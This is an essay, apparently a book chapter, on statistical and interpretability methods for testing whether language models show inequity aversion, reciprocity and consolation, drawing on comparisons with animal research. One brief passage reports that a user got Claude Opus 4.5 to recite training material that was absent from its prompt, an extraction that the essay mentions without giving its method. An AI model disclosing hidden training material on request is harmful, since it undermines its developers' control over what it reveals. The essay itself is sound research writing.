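Refusals differ by 22 − 5 = 17 percentage points between the first two conditions, but they also rise to 19 percent when the higher pay only appears in the log. The effect beyond disappointment is therefore 22 − 19 = 3 points. A researcher who ran only the first two conditions might report the full 17 points as an objection to unequal pay. Comparing the partner condition with the empty account gives a similar figure to the log comparison, 4 points. Unlike the empty cage in the capuchin experiment, the empty account adds a better reward without removing the partner.

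### Why 1,000 runs count as about 122

The researcher runs each scenario 25 times in each condition, for a total of 1,000 runs per condition. Every run is a fresh session, but the runs are not independent evidence about unequal pay, because all 25 runs of the invoice scenario share the same job, wording and pay log. Suppose the invoices belong to a charity and the model refuses its pay in 24 of the 25 runs for that reason. With another 100 runs, the researcher could estimate more precisely how often the model refuses this charity's money, but would learn nothing about how it responds to unequal pay in a different job, such as translating menus.

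Treating such runs as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares it to a reading experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences, producing 40 observations from only one participant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the mistake by counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

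The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and each counts in full. If ρ is 1, all 25 runs give the same answer and together count as one. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much the overlap costs. With *n* runs per scenario and ρ = 0.3, it is

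1 + ρ(n − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 24 = 8.2

The 1,000 runs in each condition therefore count as 1,000 / 8.2, or about 122 independent ones.

The assumed value of 0.3 is not extreme. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested whether models change their answers under pressure, found an intraclass correlation of about 0.46 between answers to the same item. That figure is on the log-odds scale, where the correlation is usually higher than for the yes-or-no answers themselves.

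Extra runs of the same scenarios hardly help. With 100 runs per scenario instead of 25, the researcher would have 4,000 runs per condition, but they would count as only 130 independent runs. More runs of these 40 scenarios could never raise that number above 40 / 0.3, or about 133. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios, with 10 runs each, would make them count as 270. As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, repeating a question averages out the randomness in a model's answers to it, but not the differences between questions.

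### Intervals for both effects

The standard error of a refusal rate *p* is roughly √(p(1 − p) / 122). In percentage points, that is 1.97 for equal low pay, 3.75 for the partner condition and 3.55 for higher pay shown. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

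| Effect | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner paid more − equal low pay | 17 points | √(3.75² + 1.97²) = 4.2 | about 9 to 25 |
| Partner paid more − higher pay shown | 3 points | √(3.75² + 3.55²) = 5.2 | about −7 to 13 |

The model clearly refuses more often when its partner earns more than when both earn the same low pay, but we don't know whether the partner has anything to do with it. The effect beyond disappointment could be zero or four times the estimate of 3 points. If the researcher had run each scenario 100 times and treated all the runs as independent, the same estimate would have had an interval of about 1 to 5 points, making the effect seem established.

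These intervals treat the scenarios as separate across conditions, as if each condition had its own 40 jobs. In fact the same 40 jobs appear in all four. If the charity's invoices produce many refusals in every condition, subtracting one condition from another within that scenario removes the charity's influence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparisons within items because they cancel this kind of shared noise. Miller gives the standard error for such paired data as

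√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the scenarios' refusal rates in the two conditions. With r = 0.5, the interval for the effect beyond disappointment narrows to about −4 to 10 points. With r = 0.8, it is about −2 to 8. Pairing costs nothing, since the runs already exist, but here it still doesn't settle the matter. By Miller's sample-size formula, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 3 points would need about 190 scenarios if r is 0.8 and 470 if r is 0.5. Without pairing it would need about 930.

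All these figures rely on a normal approximation, which *Position* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points. The 5 percent rate for equal low pay is especially worrying because its 50 refusals could come from just three or four scenarios. A cluster bootstrap, which the software library *evalci* (2026) provides, can check the figures. It draws 40 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, takes all the runs of each, and recalculates the effect. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If each draw keeps a scenario's four conditions together, the bootstrap also preserves the pairing.

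The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. If the researcher wanted to describe only these 40 scenarios, she would not count the differences between them as uncertainty, and the interval for the 3-point effect would be about 0 to 6. But most people who read that a model dislikes unequal pay will assume the claim covers other jobs too, and that broader claim needs the wider interval.

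### The regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates all these comparisons together. It predicts the log-odds of a refusal, which is the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting. In words, the log-odds equal a baseline, plus the effects of the conditions, plus an adjustment for the scenario and another for the model. In symbols,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · Shown + β₂ · Empty + β₃ · Partner + (uₛ + aₛ · Partner) + (vₘ + bₘ · Partner)

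Here *p* is the probability that model *m* refuses in scenario *s*. "Shown" is 1 in the three conditions where the higher pay is visible and 0 under equal low pay. "Empty" is 1 only when the unused account gets the higher pay, and "Partner" is 1 only when the partner gets it. With this coding, β₁ is the disappointment effect, and β₃ is the effect of the partner's pay beyond disappointment.

The invented refusal rates can be used to estimate the coefficients roughly. The odds of refusing are 22/78 = 0.282 in the partner condition and 19/81 = 0.235 when the higher pay is only shown. Their ratio is 1.2, so β₃ is about log 1.2 = 0.18. For disappointment, the ratio is about 4.5 and β₁ is about 1.5. The fitted values would probably be a little larger, because they describe a typical scenario rather than the average over all scenarios.

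The terms in brackets are random effects. The regression assumes that each set of adjustments comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide the curve is. The random intercepts, uₛ and vₘ, allow some scenarios and some models to have more refusals in every condition. The random slopes, aₛ and bₘ, allow the effect of the partner's pay to vary as well. If aₛ varies a lot, the average of 3 points could come from a few scenarios with a strong effect and many with none. A regression without random slopes would probably understate the uncertainty about whether the effect carries over to new scenarios. *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression* (2026) sets out the general form. A fuller version for this study would give "Shown" and "Empty" random slopes too. Ritov and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the animal data.

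Models may also disagree about particular scenarios. One might refuse pay from the charity while another refuses only when it translates menus. Valentin Kriegmair and a co-author allow for this in *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how models rate words. They separate what the models agree on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its reactions to particular words, and leftover noise. In the pay study, the equivalent of those reactions to particular words is an extra adjustment for each combination of model and scenario.

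### One model is more like one animal

Running one model 1,000 times is like testing one capuchin 1,000 times. Capuchins differ in age, temperament and history, so a result that holds for many of them is evidence about capuchins in general. Runs of one language model all use the same weights, and with the same prompt they differ only in which tokens the software draws.

Even that variation can be tiny. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), repeated samples at temperature 1.0 gave almost identical answers, and answers stayed stable at every temperature from 0 to 2. The paper concludes that variation across runs is noise around one fixed judgement, while variation across people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence. Some studies nevertheless use the vocabulary of human experiments. *The psychophysics of affect in large language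 models* (2026), for example, counts 60 "LLM-participants" per model. Adding more makes the estimate for that model more precise but can't show how other models would respond.

To generalise beyond one model, the researcher has to test more models, but these aren't fully independent of each other either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some models derive from older ones, partly because text written by older models ends up in the training data. Ten models from three developers may therefore provide closer to three independent observations than ten.

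Few studies test enough models to estimate how much models in general vary. Lin suggests at least 20 for a stable estimate, and would treat results from fewer than five as essentially descriptive. According to *GYROval*, significance tests on panels of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8 to 12 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. With three or four models, the researcher can drop the random effects for models and estimate a separate effect for each one. The results then support claims about those models only. Cassel and colleagues tested five models and say their results are specific to those versions.

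A finding about one model can still matter more than a finding about one monkey, because millions of people may use that model.

### What to decide before the main runs

Lin recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without it, a researcher could try 30 prompts and report only the one that worked, because runs cost so little. Animal research has had similar trouble with analysis choices made after the results were known. For example, Brosnan and de Waal turned to a second statistical test after a critic objected to their first result.

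For the pay study, the plan should name the exact model version, the scenarios, the number of runs and the comparisons that will decide the result. The researcher might require the partner condition to exceed both higher pay shown and the empty account. If exceeding either one were enough, there would be two opportunities for a positive result by chance, and the researcher would need a correction such as Holm's method. With two tests, the smaller p-value is significant if it is below 0.025, and if so, the other is significant if it is below 0.05. The researcher can revise the prompts in a pilot study on other jobs, then register the final version. Lin also wants researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned.

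**Refusals and unparseable answers.** A model can refuse its pay, refuse the job, or say that as an AI it has no use for money. Only refusals of pay belong in the main measure, and the researcher should report the others separately for each condition. Some replies will fit no category, such as "I'll leave that to you." Suppose there are 40 of these in the partner condition and 10 when the higher pay is only shown. Counting them as refusals of pay changes the rates to 26 and 20 percent, which raises the effect from 3 percentage points to 6.

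*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) marks replies such as "unclear" and "maybe" as wrong in a reading test. That works for questions with a right answer, but in the pay study neither accepting nor refusing pay is wrong. It is safer to report the effect with the unclear replies left out, then with all of them counted as refusals, then with all of them counted as acceptances. Keeping the raw replies, as Lin advises, also lets other researchers apply a different rule.

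**Sampling temperature.** Setting the temperature to zero can erase the effect. Suppose that in every scenario a model refuses in 22 percent of runs when its partner earns more and in 5 percent when pay is equal. If it answers in one word at temperature zero, it always picks the more likely option, so it accepts every time in both conditions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and Lin notes that outputs can vary between runs even at zero. The researcher should use the temperature at which people normally run the model, and could repeat the study at another temperature as a check.

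If the model answers in one word without reasoning first, the researcher may be able to read the probability of "refuse" directly from the model instead of estimating it from the 25 runs. This removes the sampling noise, but the differences between scenarios remain.

Trivial changes to a prompt's format can reverse a result. Lin cites an experiment in which models' moral judgements changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". The researcher can write five wordings of the invoice scenario and run each five times, instead of running one wording 25 times. Each wording should appear in all four conditions, with only the payments changed between conditions.

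The five wordings still describe one scenario, so 40 scenarios with five wordings each don't count as 200 scenarios. The regression also needs to adjust for each wording within its scenario. This matters when several models answer the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that adjusting only for the group of questions misses most of the benefit of pairing, which comes from matching the models' answers to each individual question.

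### What each pattern would license

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no effect. To show that any effect is negligible, the researcher should decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter, say up to 5 points in either direction. If the whole interval for the effect beyond disappointment lies between −5 and 5, the study supports the claim that the partner's pay makes little difference. If the whole interval is above zero, the partner's pay increases refusals, though perhaps only slightly.

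The interval in the invented study, −7 to 13, meets neither condition, and neither do the paired versions. The results do support the conclusion that this model refuses low pay more often when higher pay is in view, by 19 − 5 = 14 points, with an interval of about 6 to 22. They don't settle whether it also refuses more often because its partner gets more, so a headline saying either that the model has inequity aversion or that it has none would be wrong.

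The table assumes a larger study, with intervals narrow enough to confirm the differences and similarities between the rates.

| Equal low pay | Partner paid more | Higher pay shown | Empty account | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Neither higher pay in view nor the partner's pay affects refusals at these amounts |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The model often refuses this pay, whatever anyone else gets |
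| 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The model reacts to higher pay in view, and the partner adds nothing |
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | The model reacts when the system pays out the higher amount, even if no agent gets it |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% | The partner adds nothing beyond higher pay in view, but the low rate for the empty account needs explaining |
| 5% | 40% | 20% | 20% | The partner's higher pay increases refusals beyond disappointment |
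| 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% | The model refuses less often when its partner gets more |

Refusal rates of 5 percent throughout mean little if the model misread the pay log or missed the option to refuse. The researcher should ask the model afterwards what each agent was offered, and check that it refuses when refusing is clearly the better choice.

The last row shows the opposite of inequity aversion, but kindness could explain it. Refusing cancels the partner's 8 credits as well as the model's 2, so a considerate model might accept a poor deal to protect its partner's pay. The same motive could hide some resentment in the other rows. A follow-up could test this by making a refusal cancel only the model's own pay. If refusals then rise more in the partner condition than in the others, concern for the partner was probably reducing them in the original test.

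To claim disadvantageous inequity aversion, a researcher needs to find that the model refuses most often when the partner is paid more, as in the row where refusals reach 40 percent in that condition and 20 percent in the other two conditions with higher pay. Even then, the claim applies only to this version of the model, in jobs like these and at these rates of pay. The researcher would still need to run a version of the test with amounts set by a die, to rule out that the model is objecting to the payment system's decision. The model might also have learned in training that equal work deserves equal pay, and no pattern of refusals in these four conditions can show whether it did.

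## Tracing the behaviour to training and internal states

Researchers can't tell from refusals in the pay study whether developers rewarded the model for objecting to unequal pay or the model picked up the pattern from novels and newspaper columns. To learn more, they can test earlier versions of the model, find out what its developers trained it to do, or examine and change its internal activity while it chooses.

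### Comparing stages of training

If a base model already shares with a partner as often as the finished assistant does, post-training probably didn't create the sharing. To make this comparison, researchers need the model from before post-training, which many companies don't release. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used seven families of open models that each include a base model, a version trained on example conversations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. All of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer, which is small by current standards.

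Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The table shows how often they cooperated in five of the games when they could see 40 rounds. The first figure in each cell is for the payoffs that favour cooperation most, and the second is for those that favour it least.

| Game | Base model | After example conversations | After preference or reward training |
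|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 60% → 57% | 43% → 34% | 42% → 31% |
| Taking little from a shared resource | 68% → 66% | 31% → 27% | 24% → 20% |
| Paying to give others more | 54% → 54% | 16% → 13% | 12% → 9% |
| Volunteering so that everyone benefits | 81% → 70% | 52% → 42% | 46% → 34% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87% → 87% | 81% → 75% | 85% → 76% |

The post-trained versions cooperated less than the base models in all five games, which is surprising if we expect post-training to make models considerate. They also reacted more to a longer history: in the two-option games, showing 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the fully trained versions, 8 points in the versions trained only on example conversations, and 1 point in the base models. Liu and colleagues suggest that a player that withdraws after a defection changes what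 its partner sees next, so the two can drive each other's cooperation down.

This could be negative reciprocity, but games between copies can't show it, because changing the version of the player also changes its partners and the history of play. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the post-trained versions saved records from earlier public goods games. When the prompt announced a final round, showing the records lowered contributions by an average of 16 points in versions trained on example conversations and 12 points in versions trained further. Keeping the money always pays more in a final round, so a purely self-interested player would ignore the records. Fehr and Gächter use "reciprocity" to mean responding to past conduct with nothing to gain. But the effect varied greatly between model families, and hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may have affected contributions.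 A researcher could test reciprocity more directly by comparing records of generous partners with records of stingy ones, then calculating R at each stage of training.

The instructions could also explain some of the drop in cooperation. The prompt for the repeated games included an explicit rule, to aim for the most points over the long run, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. The base models may have cooperated more partly because they followed this rule less closely. Running the games without a stated goal would test this.

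The effect of preference training, the last stage, also depends on the test. In one-round public goods games, the fully trained versions cooperated about 9 points more than the versions trained only on example conversations. In repeated games, where models can respond to their partners, the fully trained versions cooperated slightly less. Testing only the one-round game could therefore suggest that preference training makes models more cooperative in general.

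When no earlier version of a model is available, researchers sometimes compare models from different companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The paper attributes this to how each company trains its models. That is plausible, but companies also pretrain on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

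Base models seem to have learned a good deal about reciprocity from human text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds. The base models won these comparisons by nearly ten to one. The post-trained versions did better on one-round textbook games and on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to play and away from habits such as reciprocity and retaliation. These results make it harder to attribute all of what a model has learned about reciprocity to post-training, though a model that predicts retaliation well may not retaliate itself.

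### Getting an answer from a base model

In the game where players pay to give others more, the base models cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time at every payoff. They may have been mildly generous whatever the cost, or close to guessing. If they were guessing, post-training taught them to understand the game, even though it appeared to destroy their cooperation.

A base model continues text, so after "Choose share or keep:" it may write another exam question or the rest of an instruction sheet. Researchers can ignore such continuations and compare only the probabilities of the permitted answers. If the model gives "share" a probability of 2 percent and "keep" 1 percent, this method produces a sharing rate of 67 percent, even though other continuations account for 97 percent of the probability. Researchers should report that 97 percent alongside the sharing rate.

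Liu and colleagues had every version write a rationale and then choose one of the permitted actions. This puts the answer in the right form but doesn't guarantee that the model considered the payoffs. Some of the base models clearly weren't just guessing, because they volunteered less when volunteering reduced their payoff by more, and in two families the base model cooperated 6 to 8 points less when it could see a longer history.

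It also helps to write the scenario as a document that a base model would naturally continue, such as a payment log that breaks off just before agent A's next transaction. A few completed logs at the top can show the format, but if agent A shares in all of them, the base model will probably make it share again. The completed logs should therefore involve unrelated choices, with each option appearing equally often. The finished assistant should get the same document, to keep the format constant. Both models should also face an easy choice with no partner, such as whether to keep 10 credits or 2, because we can't learn much about sharing from a base model that picks 2 as often as 10.

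### What developers wrote down

For some models, part of the training material is public. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document has a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They ask Claude to give weight to third parties' interests and to consider whether to respond to the stress of a user who might lose their job, in addition to the norm about other AI systems that Cassel and colleagues quote.

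Anthropic used the document in training before publishing it. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that wasn't in the prompt. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training. The recitation shows that Opus 4.5 had stored the text, but not that the stored text influences whether the model comforts someone.

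Claude's constitution makes it hard to draw a line between a rule and a disposition. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgement and good values to imposing strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also think narrow training can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the user, they worry it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about helping the user. Anthropic is using a written document to produce a general disposition, so if it succeeds, Claude will have both learned a norm and acquired a disposition.

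Published norms are still useful because researchers can look for behaviour the norms don't predict. In the money test by Cassel and colleagues, Opus gave far more often to partners labelled Opus than to those labelled GPT-5.5. A norm of keeping the same values with every AI system doesn't explain this favouritism, so it must have another source, perhaps another part of training or stories about loyalty to one's own group.

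### Teaching a pattern with examples

Developers could also train a model on choices alone and let it learn the pattern. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a 2025 experiment that comes close to this. They and a colleague had OpenAI's GPT-4o play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with different payoffs, then estimated the preferences that best fitted its choices. Its estimated aversion to getting more than a partner, β in the earlier formula, was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Its estimated aversion to getting less, α, was 0.18, close to the human figure of 0.16. A responder with that α would refuse only offers below about 1.30 dollars in a ten-dollar ultimatum game. But GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs, so these estimates may reflect a habit of being nice rather than a weighing of gains and losses.

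They then used formulas to generate a few hundred training examples. One formula described a player who cares only about its own payoff. The other added a Kantian motive, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, which favours the action that would turn out best if everyone chose it. In the version that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013, a player's satisfaction is

(1 − κ) × (payoff given the partner's actual choice) + κ × (payoff if the partner chose the same)

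where κ is the strength of the Kantian motive. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 3, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. With κ = 0.6 and a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.6, so the player cooperates. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 and defecting is worth 3, so the player still cooperates. The formula can produce the right choice for any set of payoffs in this way. This player is cooperative but not reciprocal, since it treats both partners alike.

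Training GPT-4o on either set of examples moved its estimated preferences towards the formula behind those examples. The Kantian version also behaved differently in tests unrelated to these games. For instance, its score for resisting attempts to talk it out of its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84. A few hundred examples from three games apparently changed behaviour well beyond those games, so a pattern that carries over to new settings may be one that developers taught rather than a natural disposition.

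The experiment doesn't quite show that examples without a stated rule can teach fairness. Each example paired a choice with a written rationale, and a rationale such as "we would all do better if everyone chose this" states the rule. Neither formula included a dislike of unequal outcomes. A better test would leave out the rationales and use choices generated from the inequity-aversion formula, which Chen and colleagues list as a possible source of examples. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, for example, the training data would show a player refusing an offer of 3 units out of 10, accepting 4, and giving away 5 as dictator. If the trained model's answers then opposed unequal pay for checking invoices, it would have learned a fairness pattern that no one had stated.

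### Altruism features

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model's internal activity that influence its choices. Cook and colleagues used control vectors to do this for fairness in dictator games. A control vector summarises the difference in internal activity between two prompts as a single direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, divided that difference into smaller pieces.

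Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, played a dictator game with 100 units to divide. It gave away 46 percent on average under a neutral prompt, 49 percent when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker", and 22 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous". The last two prompts differed only in that word, so differences in the model's activity between them came from the word and its effects.

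The model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers at each of its 32 layers, or stages of processing, and these numbers mix many signals together. Zhang and colleagues separated the signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers kept features that consistently distinguished generous from selfish prompts across nine pairs of prompts with different wordings and sums, then selected the 2,048 strongest. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others did the same for "zero" or "minimal".

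Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the features affected generosity or merely accompanied it. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. They ran the generous prompt but replaced selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. The largest effect came from features that are also relatively active in tasks with several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. Replacing these 328 features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while replacing 328 random features from the unclassified remainder of the 2,048 lowered it by 0.6 points. Copying feature values from the generous prompt into the selfish one made the model more generous.

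Finally, they combined features into a steering vector and added it to the model's activity under the neutral prompt, which assigned no persona. Steering in the generous direction moved the share the model gave away towards half, and steering in the selfish direction moved it towards zero. The same vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16 percent of its money, but it invested 43 percent when steered in one direction and 3 percent in the other.

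The ultimatum game results cast some doubt on the name "altruism". Pushing the model in the generous direction raised the lowest offer it would accept as a responder. A purely generous responder would accept less, so the vector seems closer to "divide things evenly" than to concern for the other player. It could also just raise small numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying the vector to three short number puzzles, and the answers barely changed. But the model may be harder to shift on a puzzle, which has a correct answer, than on a division of money. A stricter test would be to ask the model to divide 100 units between two accounts of its own. If the vector pushed that division towards half as well, it would have little to do with other people.

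### Emotion representations

The internal states relevant to consolation concern distress and affection. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, recorded its activity as it processed the stories, and averaged the activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average to get a vector for that emotion.

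The vectors responded to situations as well as emotional words. For example, when a user's message said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose changed the vectors' activity. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages from users about events such as a dog's death, a break-in and a son's graduation. All 12 activated the "loving" vector just before Claude began its reply. The researchers consider this consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy. We would equally expect this result if post-training had rewarded sympathy towards users.

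To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pairing of 64 activities, and converted its answers into chess-style ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The researchers call such patterns functional emotions, and say the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

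This experiment measured what Claude says it prefers, not how it treats a partner. But its method would suit a control that the manager test by Cassel and colleagues lacks, one where the worker finds despairing words in a file of sample sentences. A researcher could measure the activation of the manager's "sad" and "loving" vectors when the worker reports its own despair and when it reports the file, then reduce the "loving" vector and see whether the manager stops offering comfort but still gives instructions.

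### Noticing a need and acting on it

Finding a representation of a partner's distress in a model doesn't show that the model will do anything about it. Two studies of much simpler artificial agents show this difference. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) takes its set-up from de Waal's experiments with capuchins that shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Both agents gradually run out of energy, and the one with food learns by trial and error to keep its own energy up.

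Yoshida and Man's agent almost never passed food when it could observe its partner's energy level but was not affected by it. It learned to share once they coupled the two, so that low energy in the partner counted as half as bad as its own. An agent with coupling that could not observe its partner passed food all the time. An agent with both passed food mainly when the partner needed it, which is closer to de Waal's targeted helping.

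Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built an agent by hand so that he could inspect every step. This agent also helped its partner only when coupled to it. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave it a wrong reading of its partner's energy. A sham change that left the coupling intact had no effect.

Both results follow partly from the design. Passing food used energy and did nothing to meet the uncoupled agents' own needs, and Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, the partner's state could not affect his agent's choice. Language models have no energy level to maintain, and training may have given them other ways to respond to a partner's state. These studies therefore don't show that a model needs coupling to help anyone, but they do show why detecting a signal inside a model isn't enough to establish that it affects the model's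 behaviour. In the study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, a simple classifier could identify from any layer of Llama-3-8B whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, yet the model favoured defection in all 100 test prompts.

Activation patching can create a counterpart to Sanyal's wrong reading. A researcher could run the manager test with a calm worker, but replace the model's activations at the worker's message with those from a run in which the worker was upset. If the manager then offers comfort, the model's representation of the worker's state affects its behaviour. Unlike the experiments with generous and selfish personas, this one needs no prompt telling the model how to behave.

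### What an intervention proves

If a researcher changes one part of a model's activity while keeping the prompt the same, and the behaviour changes, that part can cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. But this doesn't prove that the same part produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes. Pressing the brake pedal stops a car, but a particular car may have stopped because it ran out of fuel.

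Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction that controls cooperation in Llama-3-8B. Fixing the activity along it at different values moved the probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 93 percent. When they repeated the search on new prompts, they consistently found a different direction, almost at right angles to the first. Adding enough of either direction changed the model's choice, but fixing the activity along the new one never raised cooperation above 51 percent. A researcher who had only added the new direction might have concluded that the model normally uses it to decide.

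Even a direction that passes the stricter test could belong to either a learned norm or a social disposition. Suppose developers train one model on the rule "comfort anyone who is upset", while another becomes responsive to distress without such training. Both models need one component that detects distress and another that makes kind words more likely, and suppressing either component would stop the comforting in both models. The intervention shows how a model produces the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour came from training on a rule.

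Combining methods can narrow down where a behaviour comes from. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the base version of Llama-3-8B and found that the internal push towards cooperation was already there, so instruction training had adjusted it rather than created it. They measured the push in the model's internal activity, so they didn't need the base model to play the game properly. But the push, like the cooperation itself, depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it looks more like an association with those words than a response to a partner.

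A researcher could also check whether the features that produce kind words in the manager test affect the model's decision to give credits to a stranded partner. If they do, a narrow rule about kind words becomes an unlikely explanation, though a broad norm such as "care about the agents you work with" would still fit.

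## Comparing language models with animals

Researchers can't ask animals for reasons, so over more than a century they have learned to work without them, mostly by changing one feature of a situation at a time and watching whether the behaviour changes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that language models, unlike most animals, can explain, apologise and simulate empathy. But a model's account of its own behaviour is so unreliable that a researcher testing it for reciprocity is in much the same position as one testing a monkey. The methods of animal research therefore transfer well to language models, but the conclusions often don't, because some of them depend on facts about animals that aren't true of models.

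### Five principles from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, take five principles from animal experiments:

- Design controls as a critic would. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample, and were right more than 90 percent of the time. Further controls showed that they weren't matching pictures as a person would. They had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose.
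- Vary the materials. Pigeons that learned a matching task with 24 pictures memorised the answers, but with up to 768 pictures they switched to a general rule.
- Study the failures. A surprising failure can be more informative than an expected success.
- Keep behaviour and mechanism apart. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, which leaves open whether the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.
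- Give the subject a fair chance. An animal may fail a test because it is afraid of new objects, and nobody should judge a fish by how well it rides a bike.

The meerkat example suggests using the label "functional consolation" in tests of language models when a model comforts distressed partners more than calm ones, whatever mechanism produces the comfort.

The advice about failures resembles what Alex Taylor and colleagues call "signature testing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, they think too many hypotheses predict success on any given task, so researchers should also look for a subject's characteristic errors and limits. Suppose two models each repay a favour in 70 percent of runs. If one stops repaying when the favour is 50 entries back in the log, it has probably lost track of the favour. If the other stops when the favour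 took the partner no effort, it seems to be taking the partner's effort into account.

Rane and colleagues applied their principles to transitive inference in GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. Transitive inference is the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Researchers have tested it in animals from rats to wasps.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
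| Three items in order | 100% |
| Seven animals in order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Seven unrelated words, with the order learned from feedback | 40% |

In the last task, GPT-4o saw two words, chose one, and was then told whether it was correct. No phrase such as "bigger than" indicated how the words were related. Over 60 trials, it practised only on neighbouring pairs in a hidden order (A and B, B and C, and so on), and it usually mastered each pair within three to five attempts. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. It was right 40 percent of the time, while guessing would give about 50 percent.

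Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. That may be too strong, because GPT-4o could have been able to reason about an order in the last task but failed to notice that there was one. In the reversed list, it also had to set aside what it knew about the sizes of animals. The design is still worth copying because it tests the reasoning without the words that usually accompany it. In a reciprocity test, the researcher could leave out statements such as "B shared with you". The subject model would work with several partners, see only its own balance after each encounter, and later choose which partner to help.

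### Attributing too much or too little

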